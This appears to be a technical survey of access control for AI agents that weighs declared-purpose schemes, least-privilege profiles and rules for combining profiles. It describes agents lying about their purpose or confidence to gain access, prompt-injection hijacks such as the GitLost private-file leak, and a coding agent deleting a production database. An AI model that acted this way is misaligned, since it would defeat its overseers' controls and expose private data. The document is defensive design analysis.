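McGuinness treats the agent's whole description as untrusted. It may include a field called "purpose", but the server must not use that field to grant, widen or withhold access. The approval screen must show the Approver the access itself, not only the goal, because nothing guarantees that the two match. It must also set the agent's words visibly apart from the server's list of that access, so that the agent can't write something that looks like part of the list.

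A false entry in the purpose field therefore gains the agent nothing, but a false goal might gain it more access, because the server may use the goal to decide what access to grant. If the server relies on a language model to interpret free text, a well-written goal could produce a generous list. McGuinness advises servers to start instead from a concrete list that the agent proposes and only narrow it. The same request under the same policy must then always give the same result, so an auditor can repeat the calculation.

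The goal can also mislead the Approver. She agreed to journal entries of up to $500 because she believed the agent was reconciling invoices, but an agent with some other purpose would get the same tokens. The limit applies to each entry, so a hundred false entries could misstate the accounts by $50,000. McGuinness leaves limits on totals to a companion draft. In the example, the server can issue tokens at most 200 times, but the agent can use one token for many entries until it expires.

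Another condition in the example states that each adjustment should refer to a source invoice. Enforcing it would catch many false entries, but McGuinness classes it as a success criterion, which the Approver sees and the server must not use to control access. The Approver could easily mistake it for a restriction. McGuinness warns against this danger in general and says servers should show which of the displayed limits they enforce, so that nobody consents to "a limit that binds nowhere".

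He also excludes any check on whether an action serves the Mission's purpose, beyond whether it falls within the approved access and limits. The limits hold only if the service rejects ordinary tokens for the same data, because an agent with an ordinary token can reach the data without a Mission.

The design does require someone other than the agent to vouch for a sub-agent's type. A Mission can restrict which types of sub-agent may receive some of its access. The server must authenticate the sub-agent and state its type, and can't rely on the sub-agent's own statement. A server can keep a record of the sub-agents it has registered and their types, but it has no comparable record of what an agent is trying to achieve.

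*AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) divides the work similarly. The agent proposes what it intends to do, and a Mission Authority approves the proposal and adds detail to it. In *Intent Token* (Williams, 2026), the declaration comes from the principal, the person or organisation the agent works for. The principal authorises an action in a signed, time-limited statement before the agent performs it. The agent can't forge that statement without the signing key, but if it drafts the text for a busy user to sign, the user faces the same problem as the Approver.

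None of these three proposals is a standard. An individual can submit an Internet-Draft without the IETF's endorsement, and each version is only a work in progress that lasts at most six months. McGuinness's first version, from July 2026, expires on 7 January 2027. Williams's September 2026 version expires on 8 March 2027, and Hardt's April version expired on 4 October 2026. McGuinness and Hardt list their drafts' intended status as "Standards Track", which is the author's hope rather than an IETF decision.

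### The agent explains each action

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) requires the agent to declare its goal, the basis of its reasoning and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 before every action. An enforcement component signs the declaration, records it in a log that the agent can't write to directly, and then applies the access policy.

The agent picks the basis of its reasoning from a list. "INSTRUCTION" means a person or a higher-ranking agent told it to act, and "INFERENCE" means it decided on its own that the action was right. Sato makes these answers available to the access policy. One sample policy permits a payment if the basis is INSTRUCTION, and another lets the agent close a booking if its confidence is at least 0.8.

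Such policies grant access based on the agent's own claims. Sato acknowledges that the component doesn't verify the confidence figure, and the checks he lists for incoming declarations don't include whether the instruction exists. An honest agent that is 70% confident can't close the booking, but a dishonest one can enter 0.8 and close it. The component also refuses an agent that leaves the figure out. The policy may stop an honest agent from acting on a doubtful guess, but it gives any agent trying to close the booking a reason to exaggerate.

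Sato's longest example shows the same problem. An agent infers that it should make a payment, and the component refuses. The agent asks for human judgment and receives approval. It then resubmits the payment with INSTRUCTION as its basis, and the payment goes through. Under the sample payment policy, a dishonest agent could have written INSTRUCTION the first time. The component itself logs the human decision, so a better policy would require an approval in the log and ignore what the agent wrote.

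After each successful action, the component compares the name of the action the agent requested with the name of the action that took place. If they differ by even one character, it suspends the session until a person investigates. Suppose an agent gives its goal as "refund a duplicate charge", requests `ProcessPayment`, and pays an accomplice. The requested and completed actions are both `ProcessPayment`, so the component records a match. The comparison can only detect a mismatch between action names, such as one caused by a software fault or by interference after the declaration. It can't detect a lie about the goal, although Sato claims that it automatically detects an agent acting against its declared intent.

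In a passage headed "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", Sato accepts that a hostile agent may misdescribe its reasoning. He thinks the declaration is still valuable because the agent makes it before acting and can't revise it later. The signed purpose in an AgentCap token gives an investigator the same kind of evidence, although Sato's log has an entry for every action.

Two parts of the design work even if the agent lies. The component counts in its own log how often it has refused an action during the session, and ignores any count from the agent. A policy can then block the action after three refusals. The agent can also declare that it needs human judgment, and the component must then wait for a person, even if the policy would have allowed the action. The component can safely accept this declaration without verifying it, because a false one only wastes time.

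Sato revised the draft on 30 June 2026, and this version expires on 30 December 2026. It has new guidance on how agents should set their confidence figures, a warning for figures that look wrong, and a discussion of attacks that inflate them. Sato also aims for the standards track.

### What a false statement gains

The methods differ in who states the purpose and in what a liar can get by misstating it:

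| Method | Who states the purpose | Who could lie | What a lie can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose with a role check (Byun and Li) | the user or agent | the user or agent | data open to any purpose that the role may claim |
| Workflow (Jafari and colleagues) | the policy officer, once for each workflow | whoever starts the workflow | the accesses in that workflow |
| Rich Authorization Requests | nobody | the agent, in what it tells the user outside the request | the user's consent to more access than the task needs |
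| Mission (McGuinness) | the agent, in its goal | the agent | a more generous list of access, if the Approver accepts it |
| Declaration before each action (Sato) | the agent | the agent | any action that the policy permits because of the agent's answer |

A system can limit the damage from false declarations by using declarations only to reduce an agent's access. Suppose an organisation would accept the office agent holding all three profiles at once. Asking the agent to declare a purpose then removes the permissions it doesn't need when it is honest, and lying gets it only access that the organisation was already willing to risk. Lying becomes dangerous when the organisation relies on a declaration to approve a profile that it would consider too risky for an agent with any other purpose, because the agent can then get that profile by declaring a false purpose.

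How much an Approver adds depends on where the task came from. If the office manager gave the agent its task, she can compare the goal on the screen with what she asked for and reject a goal she doesn't recognise. If the agent proposes a task by itself, or on behalf of another agent, she may know only what the agent has written about it. She can still decide, without relying on the stated purpose, whether she would accept the worst that anyone could do with the access on the list.

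## Designing a purpose profile

When nobody can check an agent's declared purpose, the harm from a false declaration depends on what access the profile grants. The "sort mail" profile lets the office agent read the mailbox and write to the notes folder, but it doesn't specify which messages the agent may read, which notes it may change, how much it may copy or when its access ends.

### "Sort mail", loose and tight

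Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which it should apply to agents, including the tools an agent can see, the arguments of each call, the data that comes back and the access a sub-agent receives. The table divides a profile into eight parts and fills them in twice for "Sort mail":

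| Part | Loose version | Tight version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | mail, notes | mail, notes |
| Operations | read mail, write notes | read mail, add notes |
| Named objects | the whole mailbox, the whole notes folder | the inbox, one new file for today |
| Argument limits | none | only messages that arrived after 6 pm yesterday |
| Recipients | anyone who can open the notes folder | the office manager |
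| Volume | no limit | 60 messages, 60 notes of up to 200 characters |
| Duration | until someone withdraws access | 30 minutes |
| Delegation | any sub-agent | none |

The profile has recipients even though the agent can't send anything, because whoever opens the notes gets what the agent wrote there.

The loose version grants the same two permissions as the original profile. A dishonest agent could use it to:

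- search years of mail for passwords and contracts, and copy them into the notes folder;
- overwrite or empty existing notes;
- write a note marked "newsletter", which the publishing program would then post;
- go on reading new mail for months;
- pass all this access to a sub-agent that nobody has reviewed.

The tight version prevents all of these, but the agent could still:

- leave out a supplier's price rise, or record the wrong price;
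- write a note telling the manager that a supplier has new bank details;
- copy confidential messages that arrived that morning into today's file.

The volume limit allows 12,000 characters in total. At 30 characters per person, that is enough for the names and salaries of 400 people, although only the manager would see them.

She could tighten the profile further by replacing free text with a form that takes a message number, one of five categories and a price. The agent could then no longer write to her about bank details. But the form has no place for a supplier's note that prices will rise after the summer except on existing orders, and the agent could still enter a false price. The tight version also hinders an honest agent, which can't read a 61st message or look up last month's price to see whether today's is higher.

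Ordinary code must be able to check each limit. It can enforce "after 6 pm yesterday" using a clock and a message's arrival time, but enforcing "only messages about prices" would require reading and understanding every message, which is the agent's own job. A blank entry should also mean "none" rather than "any", so that a forgotten limit causes a failed task instead of giving the agent unlimited access.

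### Five ways to write one

Administrators can write profiles by hand, but they may not know everything the work requires. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested this on a fictional company with six departments, using the company's policy to derive a maximum set of permissions for each. Without seeing the list of permissions, a language model wrote 600 requests that staff might make. It then labelled each request with the permissions it needed. In 46 cases, a plausible request needed a permission that its department's maximum didn't include. Engineers, for example, had no permission to read email.

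After Noyan revised the policy and generated new requests, only three such cases remained. This method is useful for finding gaps, but the lower count is not evidence that the revised limits are safer. Noyan fixed many of the gaps by granting more access. Three departments gained permission to read email, which also exposes their agents to hidden instructions.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for an operating system that requires an agent to submit a document called a Manifest before starting. The Manifest lists the documents the agent may read and write, the web domains and request rates it may use, its tools, where each kind of data may go, and which actions need a person's confirmation. The system then builds an environment with only those functions. If the Manifest doesn't mention the network, the environment contains no networking code.

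Zhao and colleagues accept that an agent might declare "data analysis" and intend something else. They aim to make it hard for the agent to do anything it hasn't declared. However, their security analysis relies on Manifests coming from trusted managers. If an organisation lets agents write their own Manifests without review, a dishonest agent can declare all the access it wants. AgenticOS is a conceptual design, and its paper reports no tests.

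A profile can also come from organisational policy. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft use a model to extract what they call an Intent Profile from company policies, the description of the agent's role and its developer's configuration. The profile has five parts:

- purpose: the agent's mission and what counts as success;
- function: the kinds of task it may do;
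- tools: which ones it may use, and under what conditions;
- data: which sources it may use, and for what;
- boundaries: what it must refuse or pass to a person.

If the sources conflict, company policy overrides the role, and the role overrides the developer. A developer can add detail where the policy leaves a question open but can't permit what the policy forbids. The system judges the user's request against the profile, so the request isn't one of the sources. For instance, analysing a hidden instruction may be fine for a security agent, but a travel agent has no reason to follow one. The tools and data parts of the profile resemble entries in the "Sort mail" table, but the purpose part doesn't, because code can't check a mission. Models therefore use the profile to detect violations, rewrite or block content before the agent reads it, and make the agent's own instructions more explicit.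 None of these uses sets a fixed limit on the agent's calls.

In Zhu and Wang's system, a model reads each user request and drafts a certificate that limits the kind of action, the records it may affect, the size of the effect and how long the permission lasts. The system hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover, then checks each call against both the certificate and the existing permissions. If the user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50, a call that enters 2350 should fail.

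Progent also has a model write rules from the user's request, but it lets the rules change as the agent learns more. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a chat service. The model proposes to allow reading mail, looking up the account and posting.
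3. The agent finds the account name, and the model limits posting to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes to allow sending email.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent accepts a new policy *P′* automatically if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for any call that *P′* allows and *P* doesn't. Step 3 passes, but steps 2 and 4 need approval. Both come from text in an email, so the solver can't determine which is legitimate, and the approver has to decide.

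These methods differ in how an attacker might influence the profile and in whether the profile can add to existing rights:

| Method | What an attacker might influence | Can it only narrow existing rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | nothing that the agent reads | no, it sets them |
| AgenticOS | the Manifest, if nobody reviews the agent's draft | no, it creates them |
| Intent Profile | requests and documents, but not the profile's sources | yes, but it relies on models to apply it |
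| Zhu and Wang | the request, if the user is hostile | yes |
| Progent | tool results that lead to a change in policy | only after the first policy, and only if nobody approves an expansion |

Progent lets administrators add permanent rules that apply to every task. In the procedure Shi and colleagues describe, Progent follows the task's policy when these rules neither allow nor forbid a call. The task's policy can't restore a call the administrator has forbidden, but it can allow one the administrator never considered. The procedure therefore doesn't guarantee their claim that a task's policy can never allow more than the permanent rules do. An administrator who wants a firm limit has to explicitly forbid everything outside it.

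### Excess permission and failed tasks

Noyan proposes combining three checks. An agent would get a permission only if its department's maximum set of permissions includes it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and it doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading the database and sending external email. The agent would have no say in the classifier's prediction. If an attacker manipulated the task description, the agent could at worst get every permission in the department's maximum set except those that would complete a forbidden combination.

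To check the model's labels, a reviewer independently labelled 60 of the 600 requests, using the same 15 permissions. The two disagreed on 20 of 688 decisions. On a second look, the reviewer had been wrong in 10 cases and the model in 8, and 2 remained unclear. The remaining errors were mostly missing permissions:

| Measure | Against the reviewer's first labels | After the second look |
|---|---|---|
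| Unneeded permissions granted | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Needed permissions withheld | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Requests with every permission right | 68.3% | 85.0% |

The same person made the labels and settled the disagreements, which may have inflated the final figures. These figures also measure only the quality of the dataset, since Noyan hasn't yet trained the classifier or tested the three checks on an agent.

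Choosing among 15 permissions is fairly easy because `database_read` covers the whole database. Zhu and Wang's certificates require more detail, which was much harder for three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to provide. On 55 synthetic requests, they identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases but the right records in only 18% to 58%. A certificate that named the right action but didn't limit the records would be like the loose version of "Sort mail".

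Zhu and Wang then ran the whole system with the same models. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system carried out no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts for a person to review. In 24 of these, the agent had raised an amount above what the user asked for, and the certificate had a weak limit or none.

The system also completed none of the 108 ordinary trials directly. In 36 of them it produced a draft for review, and in 67 the agent made a malformed call, so the permission limits weren't the main cause of failure. When Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded trials with stricter limits, the unsafe drafts fell from 40 to none, and the useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. They chose the stricter limits after seeing the failures, so new attacks might still succeed.

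Progent reports a much better tradeoff between blocking attacks and completing ordinary tasks. On the AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tasks and attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

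In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, so its rule against unapproved expansion didn't contribute to the results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could cause an update to relax the limits. The first policy without updates still reduced successful AgentDojo attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions and would have needed review.

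Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with a filter that either allows a whole tool or removes it. The filter stopped fewer attacks and made the agent fail more ordinary tasks. This supports limiting a tool's arguments, since an agent may need to email one person but not everyone.

The differences between Progent's results and Zhu and Wang's may be due to the models, the tasks or the methods. "Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents" notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as attacks stopped.

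Copty and colleagues measured how well their profile helps a model detect violations, using 887 synthetic interactions with 35 agents. They scored detection with F1, which ranges from 0% to 100% and is high only if a detector finds most violations and raises few false alarms. For harmless requests outside an agent's role, F1 rose from 8% with the agent's raw configuration to 76% with the extracted profile. On more than 10,000 recorded AgentDojo runs, the detector ranked a violating run above an acceptable one about 95% of the time with the profile, compared with 90% with the raw configuration. The profile is useful for monitoring, but an agent that evades detection still has whatever access its permissions allow.

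### Few broad profiles or many narrow ones

A profile that covers several tasks must include everything that any of them needs. Suppose "Sort mail" also has to cover finding old contracts. The agent then needs to search old mail, so the manager has to drop the limit on arrival times. The agent can now read the whole mailbox even when it only has to sort new messages. The manager also can't count on the agent to use only what it needs. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents choose the least powerful tool that would work, found agents using excessive privileges in all three of its settings.

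Splitting the profile in two would restore the limit for ordinary sorting. But somebody has to review every profile, and 15 permissions allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations even without limits on arguments. Arranging the profiles in a tree, as Byun and Li do with purposes, would make them easier to find without reducing the number to review.

Narrow profiles also leave out needed permissions more often. If an agent did 40 tasks a day and its profiles were exactly right for 85% of them, as with Noyan's final labels, about six tasks a day would start with the wrong permissions. Some needs become clear only during the work. In one of Noyan's examples, an agent investigating a fault needs only to read the report at first. The report then leads it to the source code, which it has to run to reproduce the fault. A profile based on the original request would either stop the work or include those permissions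 from the start.

An agent whose profile is too narrow has to ask for exceptions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts. They compare these prompts to browser security warnings, which users dismissed without reading more than 90% of the time. Many products offer an "always allow" button, which makes an exception permanent. Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to narrow access again. As permanent exceptions accumulate, a profile that began narrow could end up allowing more than one designed to be broad.

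Broad access can also be dangerous. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a configuration that let the agent change live data during development work.

Leaving blanks in profiles is one way to keep access narrow without writing hundreds of them. The manager could review "Sort mail" once, and code could fill in the date and the name of the new file each morning. If the values for the blanks depend on a request, the system also needs a rule like IntentCap's about which source may supply which value. Without such a rule, a hidden instruction could supply the file name.

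Zhu and Wang's system can also divide a request into stages. If a user asks it to find duplicate records, show them to her and delete the one she approves, the first certificate allows only reading. After she approves a record, a second certificate lets the agent delete that record. The agent never has general permission to delete records, and nobody has to write a special profile for the task.

### People or models

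Wang and colleagues argue that people should set an agent's limits. Of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 16 let users configure what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written policies. None used a model to infer what the user wanted and check the agent's actions against it.

One argument for explicit rules is that a request such as "fix this bug" doesn't contain enough information to set limits on the agent's access, and even a perfect model can't recover a preference the user never stated. Text that tricks the agent may also trick a model that supervises it. If the user instead writes `allow: read /project/**`, code can apply the rule to every file without guessing what the user meant.

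The product survey supports their position less than these arguments do. Companies may prefer approval prompts because they are easy to build, so finding them in 15 products doesn't show that they work. Wang and colleagues themselves describe users approving requests without reading them. They also note that some written policies are plain-language files, so a person writes the rules but the agent still interprets them.

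Shi and colleagues argue for having models write policies, because nobody can write rules by hand for every task and step, and a fixed policy broad enough for all tasks is too broad to stop attacks. Progent's result with only a first policy is good evidence for using models, because no person wrote or reviewed that policy. Noyan's reviewer also made slightly more mistakes than the model. But models miss restrictions too. Wang and colleagues cite a system called AgentSpec, whose model-written rules included only 71% of the necessary ones.

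The choice matters less when a person sets an outer limit and a model can only narrow it. A task fails if the model removes too much access, but removing too little only leaves the agent with access that the person had already accepted. The designs by Noyan and by Zhu and Wang work this way. Progent does too once it has a first policy, unless someone approves an expansion.

Having the model narrow the profile gives little protection against a dishonest agent that proposes its own task. The agent can word the proposal to get the widest profile the model will grant, so the manager should assume that the agent will have everything inside the outer limit.

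## Overlap between profiles: choosing, switching and combining

If the office manager offers the agent several profiles, she has to consider which one a dishonest agent would choose, whether it could switch later, and what it could carry from one profile to the next.

### One declaration or several

Let *A*(*p*) be the effects that profile *p* allows, and let *Q* be the purposes that the agent can get the system to accept. Suppose the agent declares one purpose and can never declare another. Before it declares, the manager can rule out an effect *e* only if none of the profiles allows it:

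*e* ∉ ⋃ *A*(*p*),

where the union covers every *p* in *Q*. After the agent has declared "Sort mail", she can rule out everything outside that profile, even if the declaration was false. But she has to decide whether to use the agent before she knows what it will declare, so one loose profile can undo the care she took with the rest. If she adds a profile called "Tidy the files" that allows deletion, an agent whose job is to sort mail can declare that purpose and delete the accounts. A check like Byun and Li's, on who may claim which purpose, helps by making *Q* smaller.

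An agent that can switch may achieve more. Write *A*⁺(*Q*) for everything it can bring about by using the profiles in *Q* in any order, as often as it likes. Then

⋃ *A*(*p*) ⊆ *A*⁺(*Q*),

and the manager can rule out only effects that lie outside *A*⁺(*Q*). If nothing passes between profiles, switching lets the agent do several permitted things in turn, but nothing new. If something does pass between them, the agent may be able to cause effects that no single profile allows.

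### From the mailbox to the public page

In the office, the effects that matter most are movements of text from one place to another:

| Profile | Movements it allows |
|---|---|
| Sort mail | mailbox → notes folder |
| Research | web → notes folder, agent → websites |
| Publish | notes folder → public page |

The "Research" profile lets the agent send text to websites, because a web page request can carry text in its address. We assume that no other program posts notes, so only the agent can put anything on the public page.

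No profile permits moving text from the mailbox to the public page, so their union doesn't either. But the agent can still do this by declaring "Sort mail", copying a confidential email into a note, then declaring "Publish" and posting the note. The system checks both steps and correctly finds that each is permitted by the profile declared at the time.

A language model's working memory is the text of its current conversation. If the email stays in that text when the agent switches profiles, the agent can disclose it without the folder, either by retyping it on the public page under "Publish" or by sending it to a website under "Research".

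| What carries over between profiles | Can mail reach the public page? | Can mail go straight to a website? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
| the notes folder | yes | no |
| the agent's memory | yes | yes |
| both | yes | yes |

The folder alone doesn't let mail go straight to a website, because the agent can't read the folder under "Research".

### Calculating what profiles can do together

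Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a way to calculate such combinations. He uses "capability" to mean an ability, such as searching for flights, so "ability" is the clearer word here. His rules state which abilities together produce another. Two rules describe the route through the folder:

1. Reading mail and writing notes together put an email's text in the notes folder.
2. An email's text in the folder, reading notes and posting together make the email public.

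The calculation starts with a set of abilities, applies every rule whose conditions the set meets, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing changes. Starting from the permissions in "Sort mail", it adds only the email's text in the folder, and starting from those in "Publish", it adds nothing. When it starts from both sets of permissions, it reaches the public email.

Spera proves the general point with only three abilities, two of which are harmless separately but together produce the third, which is forbidden. He acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but his proof still matters for anyone who approves profiles one at a time, because each can pass while the combination fails. Joint conditions are also common in practice. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections.

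*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), a companion paper, describes a telephone company whose billing and payment agents are each safe alone but together reach a forbidden capability. The paper also states that every pair of the company's agents is safe, but these two agents are a counterexample.

The manager can run the calculation once on all the profiles in *Q* instead of testing every combination, because adding abilities never removes results. If no result is forbidden, every smaller selection is safe too. Otherwise, she can look for a minimal unsafe set, which becomes safe when she removes any one member. When only the folder carries over, reading mail, writing notes, reading notes and posting form such a set. If the agent's memory carries over as well, the combination of reading mail and posting is already unsafe.

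Spera's procedure can recognise a minimal unsafe set quickly, using one fast calculation for the whole set and another with each member removed. This contradicts his claim that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is known. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow, because there may be exponentially many, but an office with three profiles has few.

The result depends on the rules. If they don't state that web requests can carry text, the calculation will wrongly show that an agent is safe when it keeps its memory between "Sort mail" and "Research".

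### Fixing the profile before the agent reads anything

Overlap can do harm even if nobody lies or attacks. An honest agent might mistakenly copy a salary list into the shared notes folder on Monday, then truthfully declare "Publish" on Friday, find the list and include it in the newsletter. Without the shared folder, the mistake couldn't have reached the public.

Fixing the profile before an agent reads untrusted content limits what an attacker can do by hijacking it. For example, an honest agent might declare "Sort mail" at 9:00 and open a malicious email at 9:01. If the agent can still switch profiles, the attacker can use the email to get it to declare "Publish", which gives him everything in *A*⁺(*Q*). If the system fixed the profile at 9:00, the attacker gets at most *A*(Sort mail) in that run, which lets him ruin the notes but not post.

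An agent that lies from the start has already chosen the profile it wants at 9:00. Fixing the profile stops it from adding others, but does nothing to correct the first choice:

| | Agent can switch | Profile fixed before reading |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent, later hijacked | *A*⁺(*Q*) | *A*(*p*) for its true purpose *p* |
| Agent that lies from the start | *A*⁺(*Q*) | whichever *A*(*p*) in *Q* suits it best |

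The right-hand column holds only if nothing from this run reaches another. In the office example, the malicious email on Monday can get the agent to copy a hidden instruction into a note. On Friday a new run opens with "Publish", and the agent reads the note and follows the instruction. The sender can then post through the agent, even though the system fixed the profile in each run before the agent read anything. An agent that loads saved memories before declaring a purpose has the same weakness, since an attacker may have written some of them.

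Fixing the profile also makes it hard for an honest agent to change its plan. Noyan's agent, for example, has to read a fault report before it knows that it needs the source code. It could end its run and ask for another with a different profile, but the new run needs the findings of the old one. Any channel that carries those findings can also carry private data or a hidden instruction.

### Removing shared objects and memory

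One remedy is to stop profiles from reading what other profiles have written, but then "Publish" would have no notes for the newsletter. The manager could instead give "Research" and "Sort mail" separate folders and let "Publish" read only the research. The tight version of "Sort mail" already keeps its file from "Publish", since only the manager can open it. A supplier's announcement then can't get into the newsletter unless she copies it there herself.

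She could keep a single store that controls access to each entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that records where each memory came from and who may read it. "Publish" might then receive only entries from public web pages. This allows more useful sharing than separate folders do, but only while the records of origin and access stay correct as agents copy and summarise the entries.

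Starting each profile with an empty conversation prevents the agent from carrying information between profiles in its memory. The agent also loses whatever it had worked out, and has to reread documents or ask the user to repeat her instructions. An empty conversation doesn't affect the notes folder, so the manager needs both remedies to reach the first row of the table of what carries over.

### A rule that remembers

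Banks faced a similar problem with analysts who advise competing companies. An analyst may advise either of two rival oil companies, but shouldn't know the secrets of both. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) turned the bankers' practice into an access rule that depends on what a person has already seen.

All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. A user may open a file unless he has already opened one from a different company in the same conflict class, so his first choice is unrestricted. If he opens Oil Company A's files, he can still open Bank A's, but never Oil Company B's.

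The office manager could declare "Sort mail" and "Publish" to be in conflict, so that an agent that has used one could never use the other. The agent could still combine "Research" with either one, which makes this rule more flexible than fixing a single profile. AgentCap applies the same idea within a session, using groups of permissions that may not be combined.

This isn't enough when two agents share notes. One sorts mail and copies an email into the notes. Another, which has never opened the mailbox, reads the note and posts it. Brewer and Nash describe the same gap. User A can read Oil Company A and Bank A, while User B can read Oil Company B and Bank A. If User A copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, User B can read them there.

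Brewer and Nash close the gap by letting a user write to a company's dataset only if he can't read confidential data from any other company's. They prove that confidential information then stays within its own dataset. Their printed proof works out all the chains of movements before deleting the forbidden ones, so it can miss a forbidden transfer made in two permitted steps. Deleting the forbidden movements first repairs the proof, and the theorem still holds. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) also had to tighten Brewer and Nash's definitions to prove the original theorems.

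The writing rule is restrictive. A user who has read confidential data from two companies can't write anywhere, since each company's data stops him from writing to the other's dataset. In the office, an agent that had read the mailbox couldn't even write to the notes folder. The manager could solve that by treating the notes as part of the mailbox's dataset, but then no agent that had read the notes could post.

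Brewer and Nash make an exception for sanitised information, which anyone may read because it has been disguised so that nobody can tell which company it concerns. They assume sanitising is possible and leave the method to others. In the office, the manager would probably have to read each note before releasing it to "Publish".

Under their rules, a conflict class of five companies also needs at least five users, and even five may not be enough if they choose freely. Five analysts might each take a different car maker but all choose Oil Company A, leaving nobody who can open Oil Company B's files. Extra agents are cheaper than extra analysts, but the system needs a rule for deciding when two agents should count as the same user.

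Brewer and Nash attach the access history to a person rather than to the program he is using, because otherwise he could open a rival's files through a different program. An analyst remembers what he read, but a new agent run with an empty conversation and no shared objects has no information from earlier runs, so it can safely start with a clean history. If the new run can open the previous run's notes, it should inherit that run's history. Otherwise, a dishonest agent could escape the rule by restarting.

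### Private data, untrusted text and outside communication

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside world at the same time. The untrusted text can contain instructions to find the private data and send it out. He adds that people often create this combination themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers, even though each tool may be reasonable on its own.

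Researchers at the security company Noma demonstrated the problem on a GitHub feature that lets an agent handle routine work on software projects. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the agent they tested could read reports submitted by any member of the public, read the organisation's private projects and post public replies. Without needing any access to the organisation, the researchers used instructions in one report to make the agent copy a file from a private project into a public comment.

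Noma, which sells protection for agents, demonstrated this on a configuration it chose. Still, the agent used only permissions that somebody had given it. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the researchers see no fix in code and asked GitHub to add a warning to its documentation. An organisation can avoid this leak by removing either the agent's access to private projects or its ability to reply in public.

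Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent has to start a new session with an empty conversation or work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. For an agent that handles email, Meta suggests reading only trusted senders, working without private data, or sending messages only to trusted recipients or after approval. Each option removes something many users want. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports similar advice from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, who recommend that no single component have all three.

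Applying the rule to the office shows why a list of permissions can mislead:

| Profile | Untrusted text | Private data | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort mail | emails | emails | none |
| Research | web pages | none | web requests |
| Publish | notes copied from emails or web pages | notes copied from emails | public page |

"Publish" can have all three properties even with an empty conversation. It reads only one internal folder and posts to one page, but the other profiles fill that folder, so the folder may contain untrusted text. A new session satisfies the purpose of the rule only if the manager also considers what the session will read.

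Meta allows an agent to make a one-way change of configuration within a session. For example, the agent can browse the web, then lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. Even if a web page has hijacked it, it can no longer send the internal data out. The office agent could switch from "Research" to "Sort mail" this way, if it never got the web back and no later run could publish its notes. But ending communication isn't always enough. A hijacked agent that can write to internal systems can still damage them, and Meta's third property covers making changes as well as communicating.

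The rule is meant to limit prompt injection. An agent that lies about its purpose needs no hidden instructions, so it can cause a leak whenever it has both private data and outside communication. Meta gives the example of a coding agent that reads only trusted material but can use and change production systems. This restriction protects against instructions hidden in untrusted text, but not against an agent whose real purpose differs from its stated one. To protect against false declarations, the manager would have to forbid agents from combining private data with outside communication, whatever else they read. An agent could then answer a customer's question about her own account only if somebody checked the reply.

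### Separation of duties

Checking the reply is an example of separation of duties, the principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive action. In the office, the agent could draft the newsletter, the manager could approve the text, and a simple program could post exactly what she approved. Overlap between the profiles would then matter less, because she could catch a confidential email in the draft before it was posted. Reviewing the draft takes her time, though, and she may still miss a false statement or a detail that she doesn't know is confidential.

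Eisenach and colleagues build some of these divisions into L3M, where an agent can never grant authority to itself. They also describe having one agent build a program that it can't run, while a second agent, which can't change the program, runs it and identifies it by a fingerprint of its exact contents.

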